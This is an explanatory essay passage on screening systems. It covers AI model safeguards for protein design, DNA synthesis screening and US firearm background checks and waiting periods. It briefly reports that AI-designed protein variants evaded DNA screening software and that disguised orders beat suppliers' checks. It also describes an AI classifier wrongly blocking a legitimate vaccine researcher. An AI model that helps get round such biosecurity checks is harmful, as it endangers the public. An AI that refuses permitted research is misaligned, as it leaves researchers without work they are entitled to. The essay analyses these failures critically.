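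The distinction between general and specialised models is also weakening. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Anthropic used its general models, Mythos and Opus, for protein design. Rules that covered only specialised models would not cover this use.

A developer can restrict a design model by leaving hazardous data out of its training. Evo 2's developers, who released the model in 2025, excluded data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, which made the model perform poorly on those viruses. This approach requires no identity checks, and it still limits the model after people download it. However, the developer can't make an exception for a vaccine researcher, because the model was never trained on the data relevant to her work. Evo 2 is also an open-weight model, so a skilled user with the missing data could train it further and might close the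 gap. The restriction works best where good data is scarce or under someone's control.

The other method is *managed access*, in which the developer gives the model only to users it has checked, preferably through a service it controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that also works on biological risks, has argued for this approach, with checks that depend on how much harm a tool could do. The most prominent commercial example is GPT-Rosalind, although it is a language model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* lists Moderna and the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit, among the model's customers. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in June 2026. Those without an Enterprise account could use a workspace that OpenAI manages.

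Managed access is better for vaccine researchers than leaving out data, since they can get the full capability once approved. But it needs staff to review applications and watch for misuse for as long as the service runs. OpenAI can afford that, but an academic group that builds a design model on a three-year grant usually can't. For that group, leaving out data may be the only practical restriction, unless a funder or public body runs the access checks.

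### How suppliers screen DNA orders

To turn a dangerous design into something physical, a laboratory usually orders synthetic DNA from a supplier or makes it in-house on a benchtop synthesizer. Screening at this point can catch people whom the AI companies missed and people who never used AI.

The supplier's software compares the ordered DNA with a database of known sequences to find *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Programs often also translate the DNA into the protein it encodes and compare that, since different DNA can produce the same protein. Harmless orders can also match, because harmful microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. An employee examines uncertain matches and may ask the customer what the DNA is for and whether her institution knows about the work. The supplier also checks who the customer is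 and whether she plausibly needs the order. This check is separate from the government clearance that some pathogen researchers need.

Human review is necessary because dangerous orders are rare. If 5 orders in 100,000 are dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest, employees have to look through about 1,000 harmless orders to find at most 5 dangerous ones.

US rules on DNA screening changed twice within a month. Ram (2026) explained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from October 13 suppliers would have to detect sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Guidance on how to do this hadn't appeared by early October. On November 5 the White House replaced the screening framework with a new national policy.

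NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
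- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher can lose her funding immediately over a violation and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The violation can also count against her institution. The government is phasing in the rules, which take full effect in October 2027.

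The policy doesn't cover laboratories with only private funding, so suppliers that serve only those laboratories have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers, and two bipartisan bills would provide a basis for that. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

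The policy has other gaps. It exempts synthesizers already in laboratories, and encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks some of the wording is too vague and criticises the 50-nucleotide minimum, 王 reports. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it new. NIST has to write the standards, test the software and set timelines for reporting, but it may not get the money to do so. Until it sets those timelines, a customer whose order is flagged can't know how long the supplier may delay it.

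### How often screening fails

The strongest evidence of missed orders comes from a test that Esvelt and colleagues at MIT reported in 2024. They tried to buy fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers on behalf of an organisation that did no laboratory work, and 36 shipped them. The researchers had disguised the orders, so the test shows how suppliers cope with someone trying to evade their screening and provides little evidence about undisguised orders. It also predates the new policy. Even so, suppliers checking the customer should have asked why an organisation without a laboratory wanted flu DNA.

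In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led from Microsoft, used AI design models to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 hazardous proteins, then ran the sequences through four DNA screening programs. The programs didn't detect the altered versions reliably. After updates, they caught on average about 97% of the versions that the team judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the team could only predict which ones would work. The result matters for AI companies because a failure of their safeguards can also make DNA screening less effective.

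Suppliers seldom publish how often they delay or refuse harmless orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on biological security. The foundation wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants access to remain cheap and easy for honest customers, but sets no numerical target for this.

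Another goal is to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. That is a good reason not to publish each company's miss rate, but it doesn't justify secrecy about false positives. NIST could also publish both rates for the industry as a whole without telling an attacker where to order.

### One vaccine researcher and two checks

A virologist at a small American university has a federal grant to develop a bird flu vaccine. She asks Fable 5 to help redesign one of the virus's surface proteins so that it keeps its shape in the vaccine. The classifier detects virology and sends her request to a weaker model. The classifier is meant to block such requests, but this block is still a false positive because she is harmless. She could lose months of laboratory work if the weaker model's design fails.

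She asks her university to apply for an exemption. A reviewer may reject the application because nobody at the university is responsible for handling insider threats, and that rejection would be a second false positive. Or the application may stall because of an error in a record, such as a staff page that still lists her at her previous university.

Eventually she has a design and orders the DNA. The supplier's software correctly flags it as part of a flu virus, but the order is still harmless, because a surface protein can't infect anyone without the rest of the virus. An employee calls her, checks the grant and the university's safety approval, and ships the DNA. But if the supplier has her old address on file, she may look like someone using another person's name. Under the new policy, she may then face more than a delay, because screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities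 such as the FBI.

If an AI model wrongly refuses a legitimate user and she gives up, the DNA supplier can't correct the mistake because it never receives her order. A supplier that screens orders can catch some of the people the AI company mistakenly helps, such as someone who tricks a model into helping him and then orders a recognisable piece of a dangerous virus.

How much the second check adds depends on whether the two fail for the same reasons. Suppose each one misses 10% of dangerous people and stops 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the share of dangerous people who pass both is

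$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 1\%,$$

while the share of harmless people whom at least one check stops is

$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%.$$

The second check would then greatly reduce the danger but nearly double the number of harmless people who face obstacles. However, if half of the dangerous people who get past the AI company also get past the supplier, 5% of all dangerous people pass both checks.

The AI company's errors and the DNA supplier's are probably correlated, because both rely on the customer's affiliation. A dishonest scientist at a respected institute looks trustworthy to both. The supplier's comparison of DNA sequences is more valuable than its check of the customer because the result doesn't depend on who he is. But when the comparison flags his order, an employee calls to ask what the DNA is for, and he can give the same plausible answer as a vaccine researcher.

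## The US firearm background check and its three-day default

AI companies and DNA suppliers publish little about how often their checks go wrong. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has checked American gun buyers since 1998, and it counts many of its own mistakes. Under the check's default-allow rule, a sale can go ahead if the reviewer runs out of time, and the FBI's figures cover these cases too.

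Congress created the background check system in the Brady Act of 1993. In *Gun Control*, a report for Congress, Krouse (2019) recounts that the sponsors originally wanted a seven-day wait before handgun sales. Congress chose an electronic search instead, which gives most buyers an answer while they are still in the shop.

### One purchase, from form to answer

Suppose a 30-year-old man goes to a licensed dealer on a Saturday to buy a hunting rifle. He fills in Form 4473, on which he states his identity and declares that he is the real buyer and that no law bars him from having a gun. Lying on the form is a crime. The dealer looks at his driving licence, but Giffords, a gun-control group, points out that federal law gives dealers no way to confirm that the licence is valid.

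The dealer contacts the FBI by phone or online and gives the man's name, sex, race, date of birth, state of residence and a few other details. A Social Security number is optional but makes the FBI less likely to confuse him with someone else. Within seconds, the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) searches three databases: one of warrants and protection orders, one of criminal histories, and one of other people whom government agencies have reported as barred. People can be barred for reasons such as a felony conviction, a misdemeanor conviction for domestic violence, unlawful drug use or commitment to a mental institution. In 19 states, a state or local agency handles some or all of the checks.

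The Justice Department's proposed rule *Implementation Revisions for National Instant Criminal Background Check System* (2024) describes the possible answers. If the search finds no relevant record, the answer is "proceed", and the man can take the rifle home that day unless his state imposes a waiting period. If it finds a record that bars him, the answer is "denied", and the dealer must not sell. If it finds something that might bar him, such as an arrest with no recorded outcome, the answer is "delayed", and an FBI examiner starts asking courts and police departments for the missing information.

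The man has 30 days from the start of the check to collect his rifle. In 2026 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, proposed doubling this limit to 60 days. That would save some honest buyers a second check, but a conviction or protection order issued during the extra weeks would go unnoticed.

If the FBI delays its answer, the dealer has to wait three business days. Since this check began on a Saturday, those days are Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the dealer may hand over the rifle on Thursday if the FBI still hasn't answered. He doesn't have to, and Walmart, for example, sells only to people who have passed. The dealer must also refuse if he has good reason to believe that the buyer is barred, whatever the FBI has or hasn't told him.

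The examiner keeps working on the case after the sale. According to Krouse, the case stays in the examiner's queue for up to 30 days, and the FBI deletes it after 88 days even if nobody has resolved it. If the FBI finds in the meantime that the law bars the buyer, it asks the dealer whether he has handed over the gun. If he has, the FBI refers the case to ATF, which has to get the gun back.

### Up to ten days for buyers under 21

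The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 requires a more extensive check for buyers under 21, who can generally get only rifles and shotguns from a dealer. Besides searching the usual databases, the FBI must contact the offices that keep the state's criminal or juvenile justice records and its mental health records, as well as the local police. If the FBI has cause to investigate a possible juvenile record further, the dealer must wait up to ten business days from the start of the check instead of three. After that, the same default applies, and the dealer may complete the sale without an answer.

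The FBI can approve a sale to a young buyer as soon as all the sources have replied and none has reported a problem. But the Justice Department treats an agency's failure to reply as cause for further investigation, so a 20-year-old with a clean record may wait ten business days because a county office hasn't answered an email.

State law prevents some agencies from giving a useful answer. In December 2024 the department knew of 22 states and territories whose laws prohibited sharing both juvenile mental health and juvenile criminal records. Another 14 states and the District of Columbia prohibited sharing one of the two. Some agencies became so frustrated with repeated requests for records they couldn't share that they stopped replying. The department asked for comments on letting a state declare once that its law forbids sharing, so that not replying would no longer lengthen the delay.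 It also proposed giving dealers a new answer, "No Known Prohibitors", when an agency hasn't responded or can't. That would be more accurate than "proceed", since nobody has checked the missing records.

By September 2024, the new check had stopped nearly 900 barred people under 21 from buying guns, according to a White House report cited by Giffords. The FBI estimated from 2021 figures that it handles about 340,000 checks on under-21s a year. At that rate, the extra inquiries have stopped fewer than two buyers in a thousand. The inquiries may still be worthwhile if those few are dangerous, but the benefit would be larger if more states could share their records. The provision expires in September 2032 unless Congress renews it.

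### How many checks run out of time

The total number of checks is a poor guide to the number of buyers because it includes checks for gun permits, and some states regularly recheck permit holders who aren't buying anything. Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026) reports 25.05 million checks in 2025, down 6.7% from the year before. The gun industry's trade association publishes an adjusted count intended to track sales more closely, which was 14.6 million for 2025, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks for December, Q4 and Annual 2025* (2026).

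Krouse calculates that the FBI refused 1.2% of the checks it handled itself up to 2018. State and local agencies refused 1.8% of theirs up to 2015. NTD's *Gun Background Checks on Black Friday at Record Low* cites an FBI count of more than 500 million checks and more than two million denials since 1998, which implies a rate of about 0.4%. That is probably much too low, because the checks include those by state agencies and the denials apparently don't.

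The newest detailed figures come from the FBI's operational report for 2025, which Giffords cites. The FBI refused about 100,000 buyers that year, nearly half of them because of a felony conviction. More than 90% of checks gave an answer within minutes, but about 4% took longer than three business days. Krouse gives comparable figures for 2014:

| FBI checks | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed at first | 34% | About 10% |
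| Still open after three business days | 228,006 | 258,608 |
| Unresolved | About 175,000 | 191,388, including cancelled checks |

The share of delayed checks has fallen by more than two-thirds, although the FBI may have counted delays somewhat differently in the two years. The number that run out of time hasn't fallen, and was 261,312 in 2019, according to Giffords' *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020). The FBI seems to have become quicker with easy cases but made little progress on hard ones.

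Most checks that run past three days never get a final answer. Giffords calculates that in 2025 the FBI reported no final result for almost 74% of them. That share may be somewhat too high, because the 191,388 checks counted as unresolved include cancelled checks, some of which may never have run late. But the 2014 figures give a similar share, 77%.

Giffords reports that in 2025 the FBI referred at least 2,232 buyers to ATF because they had illegally bought guns before their checks were finished. A referral doesn't guarantee that agents will recover the gun. The figure is also a minimum for the number of prohibited buyers who got guns through the default, because the FBI can refer only buyers whose checks it eventually completes.

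As a rough estimate, the unresolved checks led to about 6,400 more illegal sales. If all 191,388 of them were late, the FBI resolved 67,220 late checks and referred 2,232 of those buyers, or 3.3%. The estimate assumes that the same share of the unresolved checks ended in an illegal sale. The real number could be much lower, because some buyers cancelled, or higher, because a buyer's complicated criminal history may make a check hard to finish. A much better estimate would require knowing how many of the unresolved checks ended in a sale, but the FBI asks the dealer only after it has found a reason to deny the buyer.

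The 2025 figure is lower than the average of 3,600 referrals a year up to 2018. The drop could mean that fewer barred people were getting guns, or that the FBI completed fewer of the difficult checks.

These sales accounted for 53% of the investigations ATF opened in fiscal 2013, up from 32% ten years earlier. In fiscal 2017, ATF processed 3,933 late denials but sent only 38 cases to federal prosecutors, who took up nine. Some buyers may not have known that the law barred them, so a low prosecution rate isn't necessarily a failure, but it does make the threat of prison on the form a weak deterrent.

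### Charleston and a record nobody found in time

On June 17, 2015, a man shot and killed nine people at a church Bible class in Charleston, South Carolina. He had bought the pistol from a dealer about two months earlier. His background check had turned up a drug-related arrest, but confusion over whether city or county authorities had reported it kept the FBI from completing the check. After three business days without an answer, the dealer went ahead with the sale.

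Gun-control advocates have since called the default the "Charleston loophole". Giffords says the buyer should have failed the check because of his history of unlawful drug use. Krouse says nobody has definitively determined whether the arrest record would have barred him. The buyer was dangerous, so the sale was a false negative in the ordinary sense, but the FBI might not have refused him even if it had found the record on the first day.

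It is also unclear how much a slightly longer deadline would have helped, because the FBI still hadn't resolved the check when the buyer committed the murders. An internal FBI inspection found that access to N-DEx, a system police forces use to share case files, could have helped reveal the arrest record. More time would have helped only if examiners had used it to look in the right place. A default-deny rule would have stopped the sale even if they never found the record.

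### Sutherland Springs and a conviction nobody sent

On November 5, 2017, a former member of the Air Force killed 26 people and wounded 20 more at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. A court-martial had convicted him of a domestic violence offence, and the Air Force had discharged him for bad conduct. But the Air Force never submitted the conviction to the FBI's databases.

A missing record of this kind is worse than one that is hard to interpret. An incomplete arrest record at least delays the sale, but if a conviction isn't in the database, the buyer gets "proceed" within minutes. Neither a longer deadline nor a default-deny rule would have changed that result.

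Before the February 2019 shooting in Aurora, Illinois, the authorities had found a felony conviction that an earlier check of the gunman missed, but nobody had made sure of getting his gun back. Illinois gave him a firearm owner's card in 2014 after a computer search missed his 1995 conviction in Mississippi. He used the card to buy a handgun and then applied for a concealed-carry permit, and the fingerprint check required for the permit soon found the conviction. The state police wrote to tell him that they had revoked his card, but he apparently never gave up either the card or the gun. Nearly five years later, he killed five people at a workplace.

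Permits can create the opposite problem, because they may remain valid after the facts they were based on have changed. In 28 states, a buyer with a qualifying permit needs no new federal check at the shop, and the permit can be up to five years old. If he commits a disqualifying crime after getting the permit and the state is slow to revoke it, he can still buy a gun.

Other buyers never go through the check. Federal law doesn't require one when a private individual sells a gun to another in the same state, although 22 states require checks on at least some of these sales. In a 2016 survey of prisoners who had a gun during their crime, only 7% had bought it under their own name from a licensed dealer, and even perfect records would leave open most of the other ways of getting a gun.

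### What the Fix NICS Act changed

Federal agencies already had to report disqualifying records before Sutherland Springs. Congress passed the Fix NICS Act in March 2018 to make them show that they were doing so. Each agency must certify twice a year whether it is complying and write a four-year plan with yearly targets. States and tribes must have plans too, though many states submit their records voluntarily. The Justice Department must publish the results.

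The Department of Justice (2025) published its latest report on the Act in September 2025, with federal data only up to 2023. All 46 agencies required to certify between January 2022 and June 2023 did so. Every agency with a plan had fully or substantially met its targets by fiscal 2023, and so had every state in 2022. By the end of 2024, 149 tribes had joined a programme that gives them access to the databases and had added 2,163 entries.

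The Defense Department, which includes the Air Force, was the notable exception. In all three certification periods, it answered "no" when asked whether it complied with the rules on submitting records. It wrote that it had made "sweeping progress" but couldn't rule out small discrepancies. Over those 18 months, it submitted 219 records of misdemeanor domestic violence convictions and 1,660 of felony convictions. With so few records, even a small discrepancy could include another case like Sutherland Springs.

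The certifications are an unreliable measure of what is missing. The Defense Department submitted more records than it listed as created or held and still answered "no". The Internal Revenue Service submitted only 811 of 1,381 records in the first half of 2022 and answered "yes", explaining that the Justice Department submits some categories on its behalf. Both answers may be correct. But an agency can only count the records it knows about, so its certification and plan miss any convictions that a clerk forgot to enter. An outside audit that sampled convictions from court files and looked for them in NICS would give a better estimate.

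Funding, as well as deadlines, has helped improve records. Between 1995 and 2019, Congress provided about $1.06 billion for this through two grant programmes, although some of the money was for checks on people who work with children and other vulnerable groups.

### Buyers the check wrongly refuses

The FBI's search starts from a name and a few personal details, so it can confuse a buyer with someone who has a similar name or date of birth. Krouse notes that nobody reports how often this happens. Successful appeals are the best available evidence. Up to 2018, buyers appealed about a fifth of the FBI's denials and won about a tenth of those appeals. He estimates that the FBI overturned 2.7% of its denials, mostly because it had mistaken the buyer for somebody else.

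That estimate amounts to about 43,000 of the 1.6 million denials. The true number of false positives is probably higher, since some people who could have won an appeal must have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. But people who didn't appeal probably had weaker cases on average than those who did. A reasonable guess is that between 3% and 10% of denials were wrong.

A buyer who wants to appeal first has to find out why the FBI refused him, because the FBI doesn't tell the dealer. He asks the agency that ran the check, usually in writing, and it has five business days to reply. He can then challenge the record, and if it is wrong, the agency must correct it. If he wins within 30 days of the check, the original sale can go ahead, but after that the dealer has to run a new check.

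This is much better than what OpenAI offers a researcher who fails its identity check, since she can't find out why. But since October 2022, the FBI has also reported every denial, including wrongful ones, to the police where the buyer tried to get the gun and, if different, where he lives. The notice contains his name, his address and the reason for the denial. If the FBI later reverses its decision, it must send a correction to everyone who received the notice.

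The appeal procedure is for denials. A buyer whose check is delayed has no decision to challenge and no final reason to ask about, so his main protection is the three-day default. If the dealer insists on an answer anyway, the buyer may have to wait, and the answer may never come.

People who face repeated delays can join the Voluntary Appeal File, which the Justice Department set up in 2004. They let the FBI keep identifying information about them, so that an examiner can tell them apart from someone with a criminal record the next time they buy a gun. This is a sensible remedy, but it requires honest buyers to give up some privacy to stop the FBI from repeating its own mistake. For everyone else, the FBI has to destroy what it learned during one purchase and repeat the whole check at the next.

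### Why the FBI destroys most of its records

When the FBI allows a sale, it must destroy the buyer's identifying details within 24 hours. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires it to destroy records of unresolved checks within 90 days, except for the transaction number and date. The FBI keeps records of denials for ten years and then archives them.

Deleting the details of approved checks is meant to prevent a national list of gun owners, which the Brady Act forbids the government to build from these checks. If the FBI kept every approval, it would come close to having such a list. People who fear that a future government might misuse one have good reason to want the details deleted.

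But destroying the records makes some errors impossible to correct. Suppose the FBI approves a buyer in March, and in June a court submits his old felony conviction. The conviction will stop his next purchase, but the FBI can't tell that he has already made one. The dealer still has his Form 4473, but the FBI served more than 50,000 licensed sellers in 2021 and wouldn't know which one to ask. For the same reason, when an agency sends a backlog of overdue convictions after a scandal, the FBI can't look for the people who bought guns while their records were missing. ATF can trace a gun from its serial number to the first buyer, but a trace usually starts with a gun that police have found at a crime scene.

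The case for keeping records longer is stronger for unresolved checks, because the FBI already has a specific reason to doubt these buyers. In 2020 Giffords proposed that the FBI keep these records until it reaches a decision on each check. Examiners could then act on a court's reply that arrives on day 100. But if three-quarters of late checks never get a decision, the FBI would accumulate more than 100,000 names a year, mostly of people who had done nothing wrong, many of them gun owners. Keeping the records for only a year or two, and banning other uses of them, might provide much of the benefit without creating a permanent list.

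### For and against the default

Supporters of the default argue that the government shouldn't be able to stop a lawful purchase by doing nothing. The buyer can't make a court answer the FBI's letter, and he can't appeal without a decision. Without a deadline, a badly run or underfunded office could keep him waiting indefinitely.

Gun owners' worry that background checks without a deadline could be abused is plausible, because federal gun law has a similar example. A person barred from having guns can ask the government to restore his rights. But from fiscal year 1993, Congress prohibited ATF from spending money on these applications, so ATF could not process them even though the statute still allowed people to apply. The Department of Justice's *Application for Relief from Disabilities Imposed by Federal Laws* (2026), a final rule, now sets criteria for deciding them.

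The figures also partly support him. Most late checks probably involve lawful buyers. Even if late checks were several times as likely as average to involve a barred buyer, a strict default-deny rule would block many lawful buyers for each barred one, unless the FBI got much better at resolving them. Gun-rights supporters therefore usually argue for faster and more accurate checks instead of longer ones.

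Critics reply that the checks that take longer than three days often involve the most dangerous buyers. Giffords reports that in 2022, delayed checks were more than four times as likely to involve a barred buyer. Domestic violence is the clearest example. A misdemeanor assault bars someone from owning a gun if the victim was his wife, for example, but not if the victim was a stranger. Court records often leave out the relationship, so an examiner has to find someone who knows it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nearly a third of denials for misdemeanor domestic violence between 2006 and 2015 took more than three business days. In each of those cases, the dealer could legally have handed over the gun before the FBI denied the sale.

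The critics are right that late cases are riskier than average, and the supporters are probably right that most of them are harmless. There are also options between a three-day limit and no limit.

The FBI has recommended a longer period, according to Giffords. In 2019 the House of Representatives passed the Enhanced Background Checks Act, which would have extended the three days to several weeks. In one set of 2,519 sales to barred people, the FBI took an average of 25 business days to discover that it should have refused the sale, so a ten-day limit would probably have missed many of these buyers. This average understates how long hard cases take, because it leaves out those that the FBI never resolved.

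Several states have changed the default for their dealers. Delaware passed a 25-day limit in 2016 in response to the Charleston shooting, and California allows 30 days. Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Utah use a default-deny rule. A national default-deny rule would also require changing the limits on how long records are kept. Otherwise, the FBI would delete an unresolved check after 88 days while the buyer was still waiting for an answer.

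Congress could also keep the three-day deadline and require dealers to report each sale they complete without an answer from the FBI. Lawful buyers would wait no longer than they do now. The FBI would learn which unresolved checks had ended in a sale and could work on those first, instead of spending examiners' time on people who had given up on buying. Gun-rights supporters could fairly object that such reports identify owners whom nobody has found to be barred. Destroying each report as soon as the FBI clears the buyer would address much of that objection, but the FBI would have to clear far more of these buyers than it does now.

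## Waiting periods for buying a firearm

The federal three-day limit applies only while a background check is unfinished. A state waiting period is a fixed delay, so a buyer has to come back later even if the FBI has already approved him.

A state can combine a fixed waiting period with extra time to finish a background check. New Mexico's 2024 law required nearly all buyers to wait seven days, and the wait could grow to 20 days if the check was late, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge hears arguments about Colorado’s 3-day gun purchase waiting period* (2026).

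### State laws and exemptions

*Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that six states and the District of Columbia had waiting periods for all guns in January 2024. Four more states had them for certain types, such as handguns. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days. Some other states require a permit to buy a gun, and the time it takes to get one has a similar effect.

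Maine and New Mexico introduced waiting periods later in 2024, though New Mexico has since agreed to stop enforcing its law. Colorado's three days start when the background check begins, while Maine's 72 hours start when the buyer and seller agree to the sale.

States usually exempt some buyers. New Mexico exempted police officers, holders of concealed-carry permits and sales between immediate family members, according to KANW's *Federal judge rules against New Mexico’s 7-day waiting period for gun purchases* (2026). The permit exemption is sensible because the state has already vetted permit holders, most of whom presumably own a gun. But a buyer without a permit had to wait even if he had passed earlier background checks or held a security clearance.

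### Two reasons to make a buyer wait

The New Mexico governor's office defended the law as a fix for "checks that don't finish in time and purchases made in a moment of crisis", the two usual reasons for a waiting period.

The second is the impulse argument, that a person who wants to kill himself or someone else may no longer want to a few days later. For suicide, the argument depends on how deadly guns are. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that about 90% of suicide attempts with a firearm end in death, a far higher share than for other methods, so few people survive to reconsider. In Maine, suicides make up about 87% of gun deaths, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2025).

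A wait can help in this way only if the buyer has no other gun within reach and the crisis passes before the wait ends. The man who killed 18 people in Lewiston, Maine, in October 2023 met neither condition. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2026) notes that he already owned other guns and had bought the murder weapon on July 6. Maine's legislature passed the 72-hour wait in response to the shooting, but it would have delayed the purchase only until July 9, more than three months before the attack.

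The other reason for a waiting period is to give the authorities more time to search records. Police may also use the time to find out whether the buyer is a *straw purchaser*, someone who buys a gun for a person the law bars from having one.

This argument is weaker for a buyer the FBI has already approved, because the FBI no longer has his details if the record of a conviction arrives late. Extra days help more when a check is unfinished, but most states' waiting periods are much shorter than the 25 business days the FBI needed on average to finish checks in the sales to barred buyers described earlier. If waiting periods save lives, they probably do so mainly by giving impulses time to pass.

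### What Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found

In 2017, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin published the best-known study of waiting periods. They compared every change to American waiting-period laws since 1970 with 45 years of data on gun deaths.

They used a method called *difference-in-differences*. Let $A$ be the death rate in a state that introduces a waiting period and $B$ the rate in states that leave their laws alone. The estimated effect is

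$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}).$$

If gun homicides fall by 2 per 100,000 people in a state that adopts a waiting period and by 1.5 in states that don't, the estimated effect of the waiting period is a fall of 0.5 per 100,000. Subtracting the change in the other states removes the effect of national events, such as a recession or crime wave, that change the rate equally in every state.

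By this method, waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17%. But the method assumes that, without the new law, the death rate would have changed by as much as it did elsewhere. That may be wrong if legislators act after an unusually violent year. New Mexico passed its law after a sharp rise in gun violence, and such rises are often followed by a fall regardless of legislation.

The second test largely avoids this problem. From 1994, the Brady Act imposed a waiting period on some states until the FBI's electronic check was ready. Congress chose the date, so it didn't depend on whether a particular state had just had a bad year. Luca and colleagues again found a 17% fall in gun homicides. The agreement between the two estimates is impressive, but the Brady Act also introduced new background checks, so the effect of the wait is harder to isolate. Homicides also fell nationwide in the 1990s,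 and the comparison would be misleading if they fell faster in the affected states for other reasons.

The study also found fewer suicides, but the size and significance of the effect varied with the statistical model. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* quotes the estimate as 7–11% fewer gun suicides, or 22 to 35 fewer a year in an average state.

Surprisingly, the homicide result was the firmer one. Only 7% of the prisoners surveyed in 2016 had bought their gun under their own name from a dealer. If killers resembled them, a waiting period could hardly prevent 17% of gun homicides directly. This is a reason to doubt that the effect is so large, but it doesn't refute the estimate. The survey covers all kinds of crime in a later period and leaves out killers who died at the scene, and some guns pass from the first buyer to someone else.

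### Studies that agree and disagree

RAND reviews research on gun laws and grades the evidence for each effect. In Arnold Ventures' *Amid Shifting Legal and Political Landscapes*, Andrew Morral of RAND says the 2023 edition of the review found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. RAND had previously rated this evidence as limited or inconclusive. Its top grade is "supportive", which RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) gives, for example, to laws on keeping guns away from children. RAND (2026) published a fifth edition in January, so the grade for waiting periods may have changed.

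The estimates differ a lot:

| Study | Gun suicides | Gun homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, 2017 | 7–11% fewer, depending on the model | 17% fewer |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms*, 2024 | 2% fewer (from 9% fewer to 6% more) | 1% fewer (from 13% fewer to 14% more) |
| Arnold and Priestley, 2025 | About 5% fewer | Not estimated |
| Hadah | 12% fewer | Not estimated |

The ranges in brackets come from the 2024 study *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, which estimates the effect of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after they begin. If the study's model is right, each range has a 95% chance of containing the true effect. The 17% fall in homicides lies outside the bracketed range, so the two studies conflict on homicide, though their estimates for suicide overlap. The 2024 study also estimates that waiting periods reduce total gun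 deaths by 5%, with an 86% chance that they reduce them at all.

ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* reports Arnold and Priestley's finding that suicides by all methods fell by 2%. Guns account for about half of American suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides would reduce the total by 2% to 3% if nobody switched to another method. The 2% fall therefore suggests that most people whom the wait stopped from using a gun didn't die by another method.

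Arnold and Priestley also found that waiting periods worked best in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. One would expect this if the delay itself prevents deaths, since people near the border can more easily get a gun in the neighboring state.

Hadah, in a working paper for the labour economics institute IZA, reports the largest fall in suicides. He found no sign that people switched to other methods, and gun suicides rose again when states repealed their laws. Repeals are useful evidence because a lasting downward trend in a state can't easily explain a rise after the law ends. But some of his figures are hard to reconcile. He reports a 37% fall among white people, who account for well over half of American gun suicides, and that alone should reduce the total by more than 18% unless suicides rose in other groups. He also seems to assume a nationwide waiting period when he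 estimates that 3,000 deaths are prevented a year, because a reduction of 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people comes to about 3,000 across the whole population.

Together, the studies make it likely that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by a small amount, perhaps around 5%. The evidence on homicides is too contradictory for a similar estimate. The wait may not need to be long, since *Trends and Disparities* reports that waits of two to seven days seemed most effective at reducing gun deaths.

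### Buyers who need a gun quickly

A waiting period can stop a woman whose former husband has just threatened to kill her from buying a gun that evening. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Mexico and Colorado, raised such cases in its 2025 ruling, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) excerpts. New Mexico made buyers wait "no matter how urgent the need" and had no exemption for people in danger. It did exempt permit holders, but that is little help to someone who has never wanted a gun before.

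In the Maine case, the Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence replied that a gun bought for protection was more likely to be used against the victim. It also offered services to keep victims safe during the 72 hours. *Second Amendment Roundup* treats this offer with sarcasm, and the offer depends on the services being available the night a victim needs them. Even if guns endanger most victims, a woman who lives far from the nearest police station might be safer with one.

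Researchers don't have enough evidence to say how many people a waiting period leaves defenceless. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found far less research on defensive gun use than on gun violence, partly because nobody collects reliable data on it. Researchers can count suicides before and after a law takes effect, but nobody records the attacks that buyers could have stopped if they had already had their guns. Studies therefore measure the main benefit of waiting periods much better than the main harm.

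An exemption for buyers who can show they are under threat, for example with a recent protection order, would let some victims buy a gun without waiting. Few suicidal buyers would qualify. But a victim who hasn't yet been to court would still have to wait, possibly during the first days after she leaves her abuser.

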